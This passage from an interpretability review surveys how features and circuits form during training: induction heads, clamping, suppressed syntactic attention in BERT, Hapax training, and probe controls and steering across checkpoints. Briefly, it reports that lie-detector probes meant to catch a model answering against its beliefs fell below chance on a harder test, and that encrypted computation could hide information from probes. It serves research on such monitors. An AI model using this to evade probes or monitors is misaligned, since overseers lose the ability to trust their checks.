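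Redundancy can also hide a component's importance for learning, as in the small transformers that Singh and colleagues trained. Each training sequence has the form "A 0 B 1 A", where A and B are images of handwritten characters and 0 and 1 are labels. The model has to give the label that followed A earlier. The labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so the model can't memorize which label belongs to which character. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each, and no neurons. It first learns to guess between the two labels, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Then the loss drops suddenly as induction heads form in the second layer, and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

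All eight heads in the second layer become induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest, Head 3, from the finished network lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other has almost no effect. Singh and colleagues then trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each head could learn the task alone, but later than the full network did. The extra heads therefore make learning faster even though the final accuracy doesn't depend on them, and removing heads from the finished network doesn't reveal this effect.

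### Heads learn in a different order when trained alone

These single-head runs also test whether ease of learning explains the order in which the heads form. If it did, the heads that form fastest on their own should also form first in the full network.

Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and formed first in the full network. But Head 1, which formed second, was the third slowest when trained alone. So how easily a head learns by itself doesn't determine its place in the order. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 1 may form sooner because Head 3 is already there.

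They tested this idea by training networks with two active heads, Head 3 and one other. These pairs learned almost as fast as the full network, but the order in which they learned still didn't match the order in which the heads normally form. They also considered whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. Head 3 is relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5, which form later, almost never get those two wrong. But when the other heads were tested alone on the sequences that Head 3 gets wrong, most seemed to do worse on those sequences too, so these heads don't seem to have specialized in them.

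Head 1 therefore forms after Head 3 and may form sooner because of it, but can form without it. Any of these relationships could produce the same order in every checkpoint series.

### Supplying parts of an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues then asked which parts of the induction circuit have to wait for others. They divided the circuit into five computations:

1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token.
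2. That head copies the previous token's content into the current position.
3. A head in the second layer reads its queries, keys and values from the right directions in the residual stream.
4. The second-layer head matches its query to the key that contains the same character.
5. The second-layer head copies the label at that position to the output.

Their method, clamping, fixes some of these computations to their ideal result from the first training step, so the gradient trains only the rest. For example, to clamp character matching, they set the attention of a second-layer head to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. The network then only has to learn to copy the label.

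They explain why this is useful with a simple model of three vectors, $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, that have to be learned together. If $\mathbf a^*$, $\mathbf b^*$ and $\mathbf c^*$ are the correct values, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2$$

The gradient for $a_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = -\sum_{j,k}\big(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\big)\,b_j c_k$$

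When $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ are close to zero, this gradient is too, and $\mathbf a$ hardly changes. The same is true of the other two vectors. The loss therefore stays on a plateau until all three have grown a little, and then falls suddenly. If $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ have their correct values from the start, $\mathbf a$ begins to change at once and the loss falls smoothly and exponentially. A plateau in the loss is a sign that each part still being learned can grow only slowly until the others have grown.

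This also means that features can depend on each other without forming in any particular order. Each vector depends on the other two, but if all three start at a similar size, they grow at the same time.

The table shows what happened when Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the real circuit in a network with only Head 3 in the second layer.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss |
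|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Computations 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| The first-layer head's attention and copying | Computations 3 to 5 | A much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Finding the right position | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer head and copying the label | Matching queries to keys | Close to a smooth exponential |
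| Finding the right position | Copying the label | Smooth exponential |

They conclude that three subcircuits must combine: the first-layer head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

The second row is the most relevant to order. Attention to the previous token is part of the circuit, and researchers often use it to track the circuit's progress. Yet supplying it from the start barely changed when the network learned the task. Clamping every first-layer head in this way made learning much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. A component can therefore be part of a mechanism, and form before the rest of it, without being what delays the rest.

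Supplying the whole first-layer computation helped, but this result may overstate how much its absence normally delays the later steps. In a normal network, the residual stream holds the current and previous tokens added together, and the second layer has to learn to separate them. The clamp made this easier by providing them separately. When Singh and colleagues instead inserted first-layer weights from trained networks, the second layer learned much faster if those weights came from a run with the same initial parameters. This suggests that the later head has to learn the particular directions in which the earlier one writes.

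Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from a normal run, gave each one perfect matching and measured how well it copied labels. Copying still seemed to appear suddenly, so this test alone would have missed what the clamped runs show, that a network can learn copying smoothly. In the normal run, the training signal for copying was weak until matching began to work. Giving a checkpoint perfect matching tests what it can do at that point, but doesn't change the training that produced it.

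### How the data change the timing of induction

Clamping also helped explain why certain changes to the data delay the induction circuit. The loss dropped later when Singh and colleagues increased either the number of characters, from a default of 50, or the number of labels, from a default of 5.

They then trained the matching and copying subcircuits separately, each time clamping the rest of the circuit. More characters slowed only the matching of queries to keys, probably because the network had to tell more characters apart, while more labels slowed only the copying of labels. So the same delay in the whole circuit can come from different parts of it.

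The three subcircuits appeared in all five initializations tested. The effect of the number of labels was less regular, and networks sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. A bigger limitation is that these networks perform only this one task. In a language model, a previous-token head can also help with other predictions, such as completing a word that spans several tokens. It may therefore form early, as previous-token features do in Pythia, and may already exist when induction heads start to form.

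### Heads that build on earlier heads

In longer chains of reasoning, it is clearer why later steps would depend on earlier ones. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studied problems such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", where the model has to go from c to b, b to a, and a to 3. A problem with only one step is ordinary induction.

Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers to output every item along chains of five steps. In all of them, the loss fell below 0.5 for the first item before the second, for the second before the third, and so on along the chain. Another 64 had to output only the last item, and none learned the task, even though their chains had only three steps.

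To see how the heads form, Muşat traced the circuit in a 24-layer model trained on four-step chains. After 450 passes through the data with little progress, an induction head appeared abruptly and retrieved the first item. A head in the next layer soon began using the induction head's output to retrieve the second item. Two more heads then formed in the following layers, each reusing the earlier heads to follow the chain one step further.

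The fixed order in 64 runs is not very strong evidence of dependence by itself, because later items need more layers and would probably come later even if each had a separate circuit. The reuse of earlier heads is better evidence, though Muşat followed it through training in only one model. The models trained to output only the last item failed, which also fits dependence, but they received less training signal and Muşat trained them for only 10,000 steps. A more direct test would stop the first induction head from forming without changing the targets.

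Muşat suggests that natural language contains many tasks of increasing difficulty, which may let models build such chains one head at a time. Number agreement could work this way. A plural feature immediately helps a model predict "are" after "The keys", and the model could later reuse that feature in sentences where the verb is further from its subject.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

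*Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes the kind of experiment that Muşat's results call for, in which researchers stopped an early structure from forming. They used BERT, which can attend to the words on both sides of a masked word. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. If the masked word is "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". The researchers measured this syntactic attention by how often the best head for each relation attends most to the correct word.

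BLiMP tests grammatical ability with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give 50%. In all three training runs, syntactic attention rose sharply and leveled off, and accuracy on BLiMP started to rise quickly just afterwards. Both changes happened during one steep drop in the loss, between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

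To test whether the ability depends on this attention, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{MLM}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{MLM}$ is the normal loss on masked words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$. The score $\gamma(x_i, x_j)$ is the largest attention weight in any head from one word to the other, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it.

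The table gives averages over three runs per condition.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

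Lasting suppression removed the sudden rise in grammatical ability. The researchers conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the suppressed models still scored 62% to 67%, well above chance, so they learned some grammar in another way. Rewarding syntactic attention did not make the models clearly better at grammar. Some syntactic attention may be enough, since grammatical ability began to rise in these models before syntactic attention leveled off.

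The researchers also changed when syntactic attention formed by removing the penalty at different points in training. No matter when it formed, grammatical ability rose afterward. This is stronger evidence of dependence than the original order, because something like the learning rate schedule would not shift both times together.

Penalizing syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps made it appear earlier and more strongly once the penalty was gone. The loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower than normal, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Penalizing syntactic attention for much longer prevented its sharp rise, even after the penalty ended.

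The likely reason is that syntactic attention competes with another strategy. When a penalty suppresses syntactic attention, the loss has its own sudden drop at about 6,000 steps, as the models get better at using distant context. Their attention also depends less on how close words are. Removing the penalty during this drop produced the worst models. Syntactic attention therefore seems to help grammatical ability while holding back other useful ways of using context.

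### Why finished models show no correlation

The researchers compared 25 finished BERT models trained from different seeds and found no relationship between a model's amount of syntactic attention and either its BLiMP accuracy or its loss. If grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, one might expect models with more of it to be better at grammar.

The $R^2$ values reported for this are −317 and −2,821, but a regression line fitted to the data in the usual way can't have an $R^2$ below zero. These numbers therefore don't measure how strong the correlation is, and the conclusion has to rest on the plotted data.

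Even if there were truly no correlation, the second feature could still depend on the first. All 25 models may have enough syntactic attention that the remaining differences between them don't matter. A correlation would also have been ambiguous, since some runs might have learned everything better. Only the experiments that changed syntactic attention during training can separate these explanations.

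### Did the penalty harm more than its target?

The penalty might have damaged grammatical ability in some other way. It applies to attention between grammatically related words regardless of that attention's purpose. Related words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed models were also worse at predicting masked words, so their worse grammar could just be part of worse performance overall.

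The models with rewarded syntactic attention are evidence against this last explanation. Their loss was much higher than that of the suppressed models (2.39 compared with 2.02 at 100,000 steps), but their BLiMP accuracy was normal, so general damage alone is not enough to lower it.

The loss of local attention could still explain the harm to grammar, because rewarding attention between grammatically related words leaves plenty of attention on nearby ones. The researchers accept that the cause could be a structure closely associated with syntactic attention. A useful control would be to penalize attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically related. If this harmed grammar just as much, the cause would be the loss of local attention.

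### Removing the reward for copying

A more recent experiment includes a control for general damage. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sudden formation of induction heads is a prerequisite for other kinds of in-context learning. They focused on what they call abstractive tasks, whose answers are not in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

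Their training method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that an induction head could predict. For example, if "public static" has already occurred in a text, the model isn't trained to predict "static" when the phrase occurs again. They used this method to train a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. It removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. For comparison, they trained a normal model and, for the first 5,000 steps only, a model that ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random.

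| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Loss on normal text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The random control shows that having fewer training tokens doesn't explain the loss of copying. At the end of training, Hapax still lowered copying accuracy by 66%. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a high induction score, most of them suddenly. In the Hapax model, only one head did, and it took about 1,800 steps to form.

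The abstractive abilities nevertheless appeared at about the same time in both models. At the end of training, average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for Hapax. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, the normal model scored 15.1% and Hapax 22.1%. Hapax may have scored higher partly because the normal model copied wrong answers from the prompt, so this difference doesn't show that Hapax models are better at the tasks themselves. But the results show that these abilities don't need the sudden formation of many induction heads.

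These results don't show that the abilities need no induction, because one strong induction head and some weaker ones still formed. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that ignored approximate repetitions, bringing the share of ignored tokens to 52.5%. Copying accuracy fell by 89%. Accuracy on the abstractive tasks also fell, to 12.8% when the prompt didn't contain the answer. This could mean that the tasks need some induction, or that the model had lost too much of its other training signal. The random control can't distinguish between these explanations because it ignored only 31.7% of the tokens. The main models also come from a single seed, though two more seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

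Hapax removes the reward for copying and also trains the model not to copy. Wherever the loss still counts, the current pair of tokens never matches an earlier one, so copying what followed the last occurrence of a token would always be wrong.

The experiment also changes how to interpret the bump in the loss that Olsson and colleagues described. Their measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, improves suddenly in the normal model but not under Hapax. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that an induction head can't predict, the sudden improvement disappeared from the normal model too. The measure seems to mainly reflect copying, so it's much less surprising that it improves when induction heads form.

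### Why some induction heads still formed

Previous-token heads may explain why induction didn't disappear completely under Hapax. These heads have other uses, such as combining the fragments of a word, so a model can learn them even when training doesn't reward copying.

To test this, Şahin and colleagues took a normally trained model at step 5,000 and found a layer with previous-token heads but no strong induction heads in it or any earlier layer. They inserted that layer's output into a copy of the model that still had its initial random parameters. The highest induction score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded most were also among the strongest induction heads at the end of normal training.

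A score of 0.122 is far from that of a working induction head, but the experiment shows that previous-token information alone gives some heads a slight tendency towards induction before they have learned anything. If a previous-token head forms early, training could then strengthen whichever heads already have this tendency. This is a plausible way for one feature to influence whether and where another forms.

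### Changing the data or the architecture

Penalties and masks are not the only way to change a feature during training. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, calculate which changes in the training data should produce a desired change inside the model. They use a matrix $\chi$ that records how measurements of the model's components respond to a slight increase in each kind of data. If $d\mu$ is the desired change in those measurements, the smallest change in the data that should produce it is

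$$dh = \chi^\dagger\, d\mu$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$. In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to tokens associated with induction made the induction circuit form earlier. Giving them less weight delayed it or prevented it. When Chen and colleagues removed influential sequences from a limited part of Pythia's training, they had only delayed the heads or made them weaker for a while, so how long the intervention lasts may matter.

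Researchers could use this method to test dependence by delaying A and checking whether B is delayed by the same amount. But the tokens changed to delay A may also help teach B directly. In that case B would be late even if it didn't need A, so researchers would have to show that the change in the data doesn't affect B when A is already present.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a different result for models with a built-in component for copying from the context. On repeated random sequences with a total length of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of the same kind had 13 to 15. The models with the built-in component were also better at copying. They formed fewer induction heads because the component already did the same job. So when a feature fails to form after an intervention, researchers also need to check whether the model still had any use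 for it.

### A later head that corrects an earlier one

A later feature may depend on an earlier one because the earlier one causes errors that the later one can correct. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a possible case in indirect object identification, where the model should choose "Mary" over "John", the name that occurs twice. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name. At step 2000, Pythia-160M chose the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was still improving.

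At this stage, several attention heads copy the repeated name to the output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' output with its average on prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference for "John" weakened. In the finished model, another head lowers the probability of the repeated name. At step 2000, less than 1% of this head's attention was on the second "John", but by step 3000 it was 85%. Copying also came before suppression in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

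The period of wrong answers also occurred in all nine additional runs of Pythia-160M that they tested. By the same calculation as before, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 512. This is evidence that the period recurs, but it doesn't explain why suppression comes later.

The suppressing head may have been unable to form until other parts of the model produced the information it reads. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's parameters from the finished model into the early one, leaving everything else unchanged.

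| Model | Early checkpoint | Accuracy after the transplant | Share of the gap to the finished model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Step 2000 | 68.7% | 35.3% |
| Pythia-410M | Step 2000 | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | Step 1000 | 81.0% | 40.5% |

The last column is the average difference between the two names' scores. The transplanted head worked quite well in all three models, so they already contained much of the information it needs. A lack of input is therefore unlikely to be the only reason it formed late.

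Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model copies repeated names too readily, but say the training data could also explain the order. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

Hapax comes close to this experiment, since it greatly reduces copying. In the Hapax model, six of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token an induction head would copy made that token less probable, compared with two in the normal model. Suppression can evidently form without strong copying. But Hapax rewards the model for avoiding repetitions, so these heads may have formed for a reason that doesn't exist in normal training. A better test would stop the copying heads from forming while leaving the loss on repeated names unchanged.

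## Could the feature be only a correlate of something else?

A probe can detect a property that the model never uses if that property usually occurs with one the model does use. The point in training when the probe starts to succeed then marks when the model learned the property it uses.

### An invented example

Suppose a model uses the grammatical number of the subject to choose between "is" and "are", and never computes how many objects the subject refers to. The two properties match for most nouns, but "scissors" is plural and can refer to one object, while "furniture" is singular and usually refers to several.

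Researchers train a probe for B on sentences in which A and B agree 95% of the time. The activations contain only A, so the best the probe can do is read A and report it as B. If a probe for A has accuracy $a$, and makes errors equally often whether or not A and B agree, the accuracy of the probe for B is

$$b = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

where $q$ is the share of test sentences in which A and B agree. Subtracting chance from both sides gives

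$$b - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2q-1)\big(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With $q = 0.95$, B's curve rises above chance exactly when A's does, but nine-tenths as far. The table applies the formula to four invented checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Probe for A | Probe for B, usual sentences ($q = 0.95$) | Probe for B, A and B independent ($q = 0.5$) | Probe for B, A and B always differ ($q = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
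| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 80% | 77% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 99% | 94% | 50% | 1% |

A 70% threshold puts the onset of both properties at checkpoint 3. The problem is visible only in the last two columns. When A and B are independent, the probe for B never beats chance, and when they always differ, it gets worse as A forms.

A probe that fails on the new sentences was not relying on B, but the model may still represent B. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) notes that probes trained on correlated data can rely on the wrong property. This could happen even if the activations contain both properties. To find out when B forms, researchers should therefore also train the probe on sentences in which A and B are independent.

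In controlled tests with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract properties with high accuracy even when the model's task didn't require them.

### Random labels

A probe may also succeed by memorizing words. For example, it could learn that "walk" is a verb by recognizing the word, without using any grammatical information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and researchers train a second probe to predict these labels. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus the second probe's accuracy on the control task.

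Two later papers criticize this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the task rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random parameters. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so researchers have to measure it again at every checkpoint.

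Control tasks also don't detect correlates. In the invented example, the labels for B follow A, so they are far from random and the probe for B would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion unless researchers have also ruled out correlated properties.

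### The untrained checkpoint

A probe can read some properties from a network before any training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a simple feature that a linear probe could read from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. If we dated this feature's onset by probe accuracy alone, we would place it at step 0.

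This baseline varies with the task. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probed small transformers that follow a chain of links, and found that accuracy on an untrained model was within 0.008 of chance. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) added a vector to the activations of OLMo 3 32B and trained a probe to choose among nine possible answers about it, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 18.3% at step 0 and 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. Doubling the strength of the vector raised accuracy at step 0 to 30.5%. If onset were defined as the first step where accuracy reaches 25%, it would be step 0 with the stronger vector but later with the original one.

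An early date for a feature is hard to interpret without a step 0 baseline. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, probed six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints, starting at step 1000. The probes were almost perfect at every size from that checkpoint on. Xun concludes that the information becomes readable essentially as soon as training begins, but it may have been just as readable before training.

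The file for step 0 also has to contain the untrained model. Xun found that a widely used public copy of Pythia-2.8B had identical parameters under different step labels. If the file labeled "step 0" contains trained parameters, the baseline will be too high and may hide real learning.

Even a clear gain over the baseline doesn't rule out a correlate, because training also forms the property that the correlate goes along with.

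### Test sentences that break the correlation

*Decodability Is Not Validity* proposes testing this more directly by keeping the target property fixed and varying the correlated one. If the probe's score changes, the probe depends on the correlated property.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applied this idea to probes meant to detect whether a model's answer matches what it believes. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But on a test that separated truth from compliance with the prompt, all but one of them scored below chance, much like the last column of the invented table.

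Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B for moral content. The probe first had to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Its onset was step 1000, or about 2 billion tokens. But the probe could succeed just by recognizing words like "betrayed", so Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which the action stays the same and milder words determine its moral status, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. On these pairs, the average onset over four seeds was step 5000.

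The new pairs don't remove word cues completely, since a classifier that saw only which words occurred still reached 63%. A test on a new kind of sentence gives better evidence that the model combines words. The probe was trained on three kinds of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost no contrasting words with them. It still worked, so it can't have relied only on particular words.

In all such tests, researchers can break only the correlations they have thought of, so a property that passes may still be a correlate of something else.

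### Removing or adding a direction at each checkpoint

The previous controls concern what a probe reads. Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by removing it from the activations, or steering the model by adding more of it, and seeing whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes earlier work that removed information found by probes. In that work, how well a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the task depended on it.

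Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, steered successive Pythia checkpoints. Each prompt paired several names with items, added distracting text, and then asked which item belonged to one of the names. When the model answered wrongly, they pushed its activations from the wrong answer towards the right one, towards the probe's answer, or in a random direction. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each push corrected.

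| Model | Step | Towards the right answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Between steps 1000 and 8000, Pythia-1.4B's output began to respond strongly to steering in the correct direction. Steering in the direction given by the probe's answer would suggest a later and more gradual change. The two are identical whenever the probe is right, so their results differ only because of prompts on which the probe was wrong. Steering by the probe's answer can therefore date the feature too late if the probe is poor. The researchers also steered at different layers at different checkpoints, which could account for some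 of the change over time.

Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that even successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) therefore measures how far steering pushes a feature beyond the values it takes in ordinary text. An effect that appears only far outside this range is weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

Failed steering is ambiguous too. Xun added each probe's direction to the activations and found no significant effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the other five effects went the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps. The probes may have found only correlates, or the model may use the features along different directions, since a direction that separates two groups of examples need not be the one that later layers read. Xun's measurements were also noisy in the two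 largest models, where even the largest effect in the study would have been smaller than the typical effect of adding a random direction.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information, because other directions may also carry it. Training a new probe after the removal can show whether any of the information is left. Ge and colleagues removed groups of crosscoder features instead. At checkpoints throughout the training of Pythia-160M, removing tens of features was enough to disrupt verb agreement and two other tasks.

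Ablation and steering test whether the model uses a direction, but they don't show which property the direction represents. In the invented example, the probe for B has learned the direction for A. Removing that direction would harm the model's choice of verb, so B would appear to matter. So researchers first have to find the direction using examples that separate the two properties.

| Measurement | Would B in the invented example pass? | What the onset means |
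|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy above chance | Yes | A probe can read the property, perhaps even before training |
| Accuracy above random labels | Yes | The property is easier to read than arbitrary labels for the same words |
| Accuracy above step 0 | Yes | Training has made the property easier to read |
| Accuracy with A and B independent | No | The activations contain information about B that doesn't come from A |
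| Effect of removing or adding the probe's direction | Yes, because the direction is A's | The output depends on the direction, or responds to it |

### Early features take up more of the representation

A feature that forms early and is prominent in the activations doesn't necessarily matter. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute several features that were equally important by design. Each feature had its own output, and the features were statistically independent, so none could be a correlate of another.

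In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one later. It eventually computed both perfectly on new inputs.

They then measured how much of the variation in the activations each feature explained. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, with the average subtracted, and $W$ gives the best linear prediction of that vector from the feature's value $f(x)$, the share is

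$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard feature only about 5%. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

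The researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first to separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and these spread it over more dimensions. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

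Frequency had a similar effect. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks computed both perfectly. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier features tended to explain more variance. Another experiment used English sentences generated from a grammar. Near the output, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there are many possible nouns but only two grammatical numbers.

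The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, even though they learned color first. With one common optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the simple networks eventually favored the hard feature slightly.

The weakly represented features still affected the output. In one of the simple networks, adding or subtracting a feature's direction changed the output for that feature on every input without affecting the output for the other feature. The hard feature required a smaller change because its two values were closer together in the activations. Comparing features by how far they shift the activations would therefore underestimate the hard feature's importance.

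These experiments used small networks trained to report each feature, so the size of the bias in language models is unknown. In practice, the more prominent features may also be the more important ones. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of an image classifier in which simpler features tended to form earlier and to matter more for the network's decisions. But a feature's early formation or large size is not in itself evidence that the model relies on it.

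The bias also affects which features researchers find. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders minimize squared reconstruction error, so they favor features with high variance. A weak feature may be missing from the dictionary or, as with the crosscoder artefacts described earlier, appear to form late. Interventions don't fully solve this, because researchers usually use the same tools to choose what to intervene on. The follow-up gives the extreme case of encryption schemes that allow computation on data without decrypting it, so a system can use information that no simple probe could read.

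### What timing can and can't rule out

If two properties become readable at the same time, we can't tell from the timing alone whether one is a correlate of the other or both are parts of one circuit that formed together. Singh and colleagues analyzed a model of three vectors in which parts form together because each can grow only as the others do.

A pure correlate should become readable at the same time as the property behind it, so a gap between the two is evidence against pure correlation. This holds only if researchers measure both equally well. In the invented example, an accuracy threshold of 78% would put the onset of A at checkpoint 3 and the onset of B at checkpoint 4, even though the probe for B detects only A. Rescaling each curve to run from its starting accuracy to its final accuracy removes this gap, because both curves have risen 61% of the way at checkpoint 3.

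Rescaling won't correct every difference in measurement. The 4,000-step delay that Reblitz-Richardson found may partly reflect sentence length. The probe read activations averaged over all tokens, so a single contrasting word contributes less in a long sentence than in a short one like "She betrayed the woman". A fair comparison would use the same sentences, layer and number of training examples for both properties. Even then, a gap rules out only the correlate that researchers tested, because a third property that formed at the later date could still explain the result.

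The main rival explanation for the plural feature at "to" in "The keys to the cabinet" is that the model has merely copied the word "keys". Nouns with the same singular and plural form could help test this, because a copy of "sheep" is the same in "These sheep near the gate are" and "This sheep near the gate is". If a probe could read number after "keys" much earlier in training than after "sheep", and the probes were equally sensitive, the earlier probe was probably detecting the copied word. If it could read both at the same time, copying the word alone would not be enough to explain the feature. The model might still have worked out the number at "sheep" from "these" and copied that along with the word, so researchers would also have to remove the number information at "near" and check whether the choice of verb changes.

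## Can the training signal show that a feature is a by-product of shared parameters?

A probe at "to" would detect plurality even if it were only a by-product of a computation that the model needs at "cabinet", but the probe wouldn't show where the feature came from. Removing the feature could show that the model doesn't use it at "to", but not why it formed. Rofin and colleagues therefore trace the training signal. They split every parameter change into direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing, and measure how much each part changes a chosen feature.

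### Splitting the gradient at one position

Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $r$ be the residual stream at one chosen position $i$ and layer. The split relies on an operation called stop-gradient, which leaves a value unchanged when the model runs but treats it as a constant when the training program computes derivatives. Applying it to $r$ gives a loss $L_j^{sg}$ that equals $L_j$, but whose gradient leaves out every path through $r$. The difference between the two gradients is the signal that does pass through $r$:

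$$\nabla L_{\text{direct}} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{sg}$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{sg}\big)$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{shared}} = \sum_j \nabla L_j^{sg}$$

Positions before $i$ can't attend to $r$, so the stop-gradient doesn't change their gradients, and they contribute only to the shared part. For the other positions, the stop-gradient terms cancel when we add the three lines, leaving the whole gradient.

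A model with one parameter $\theta$ and two positions shows all three parts. Let $r_1 = \theta x_1$ and $r_2 = \theta x_2$, and suppose that the first prediction is $r_1$ and the second is $r_1 + r_2$. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two errors and each loss is half the squared error, then

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = e_1x_1 + e_2x_1 + e_2x_2$$

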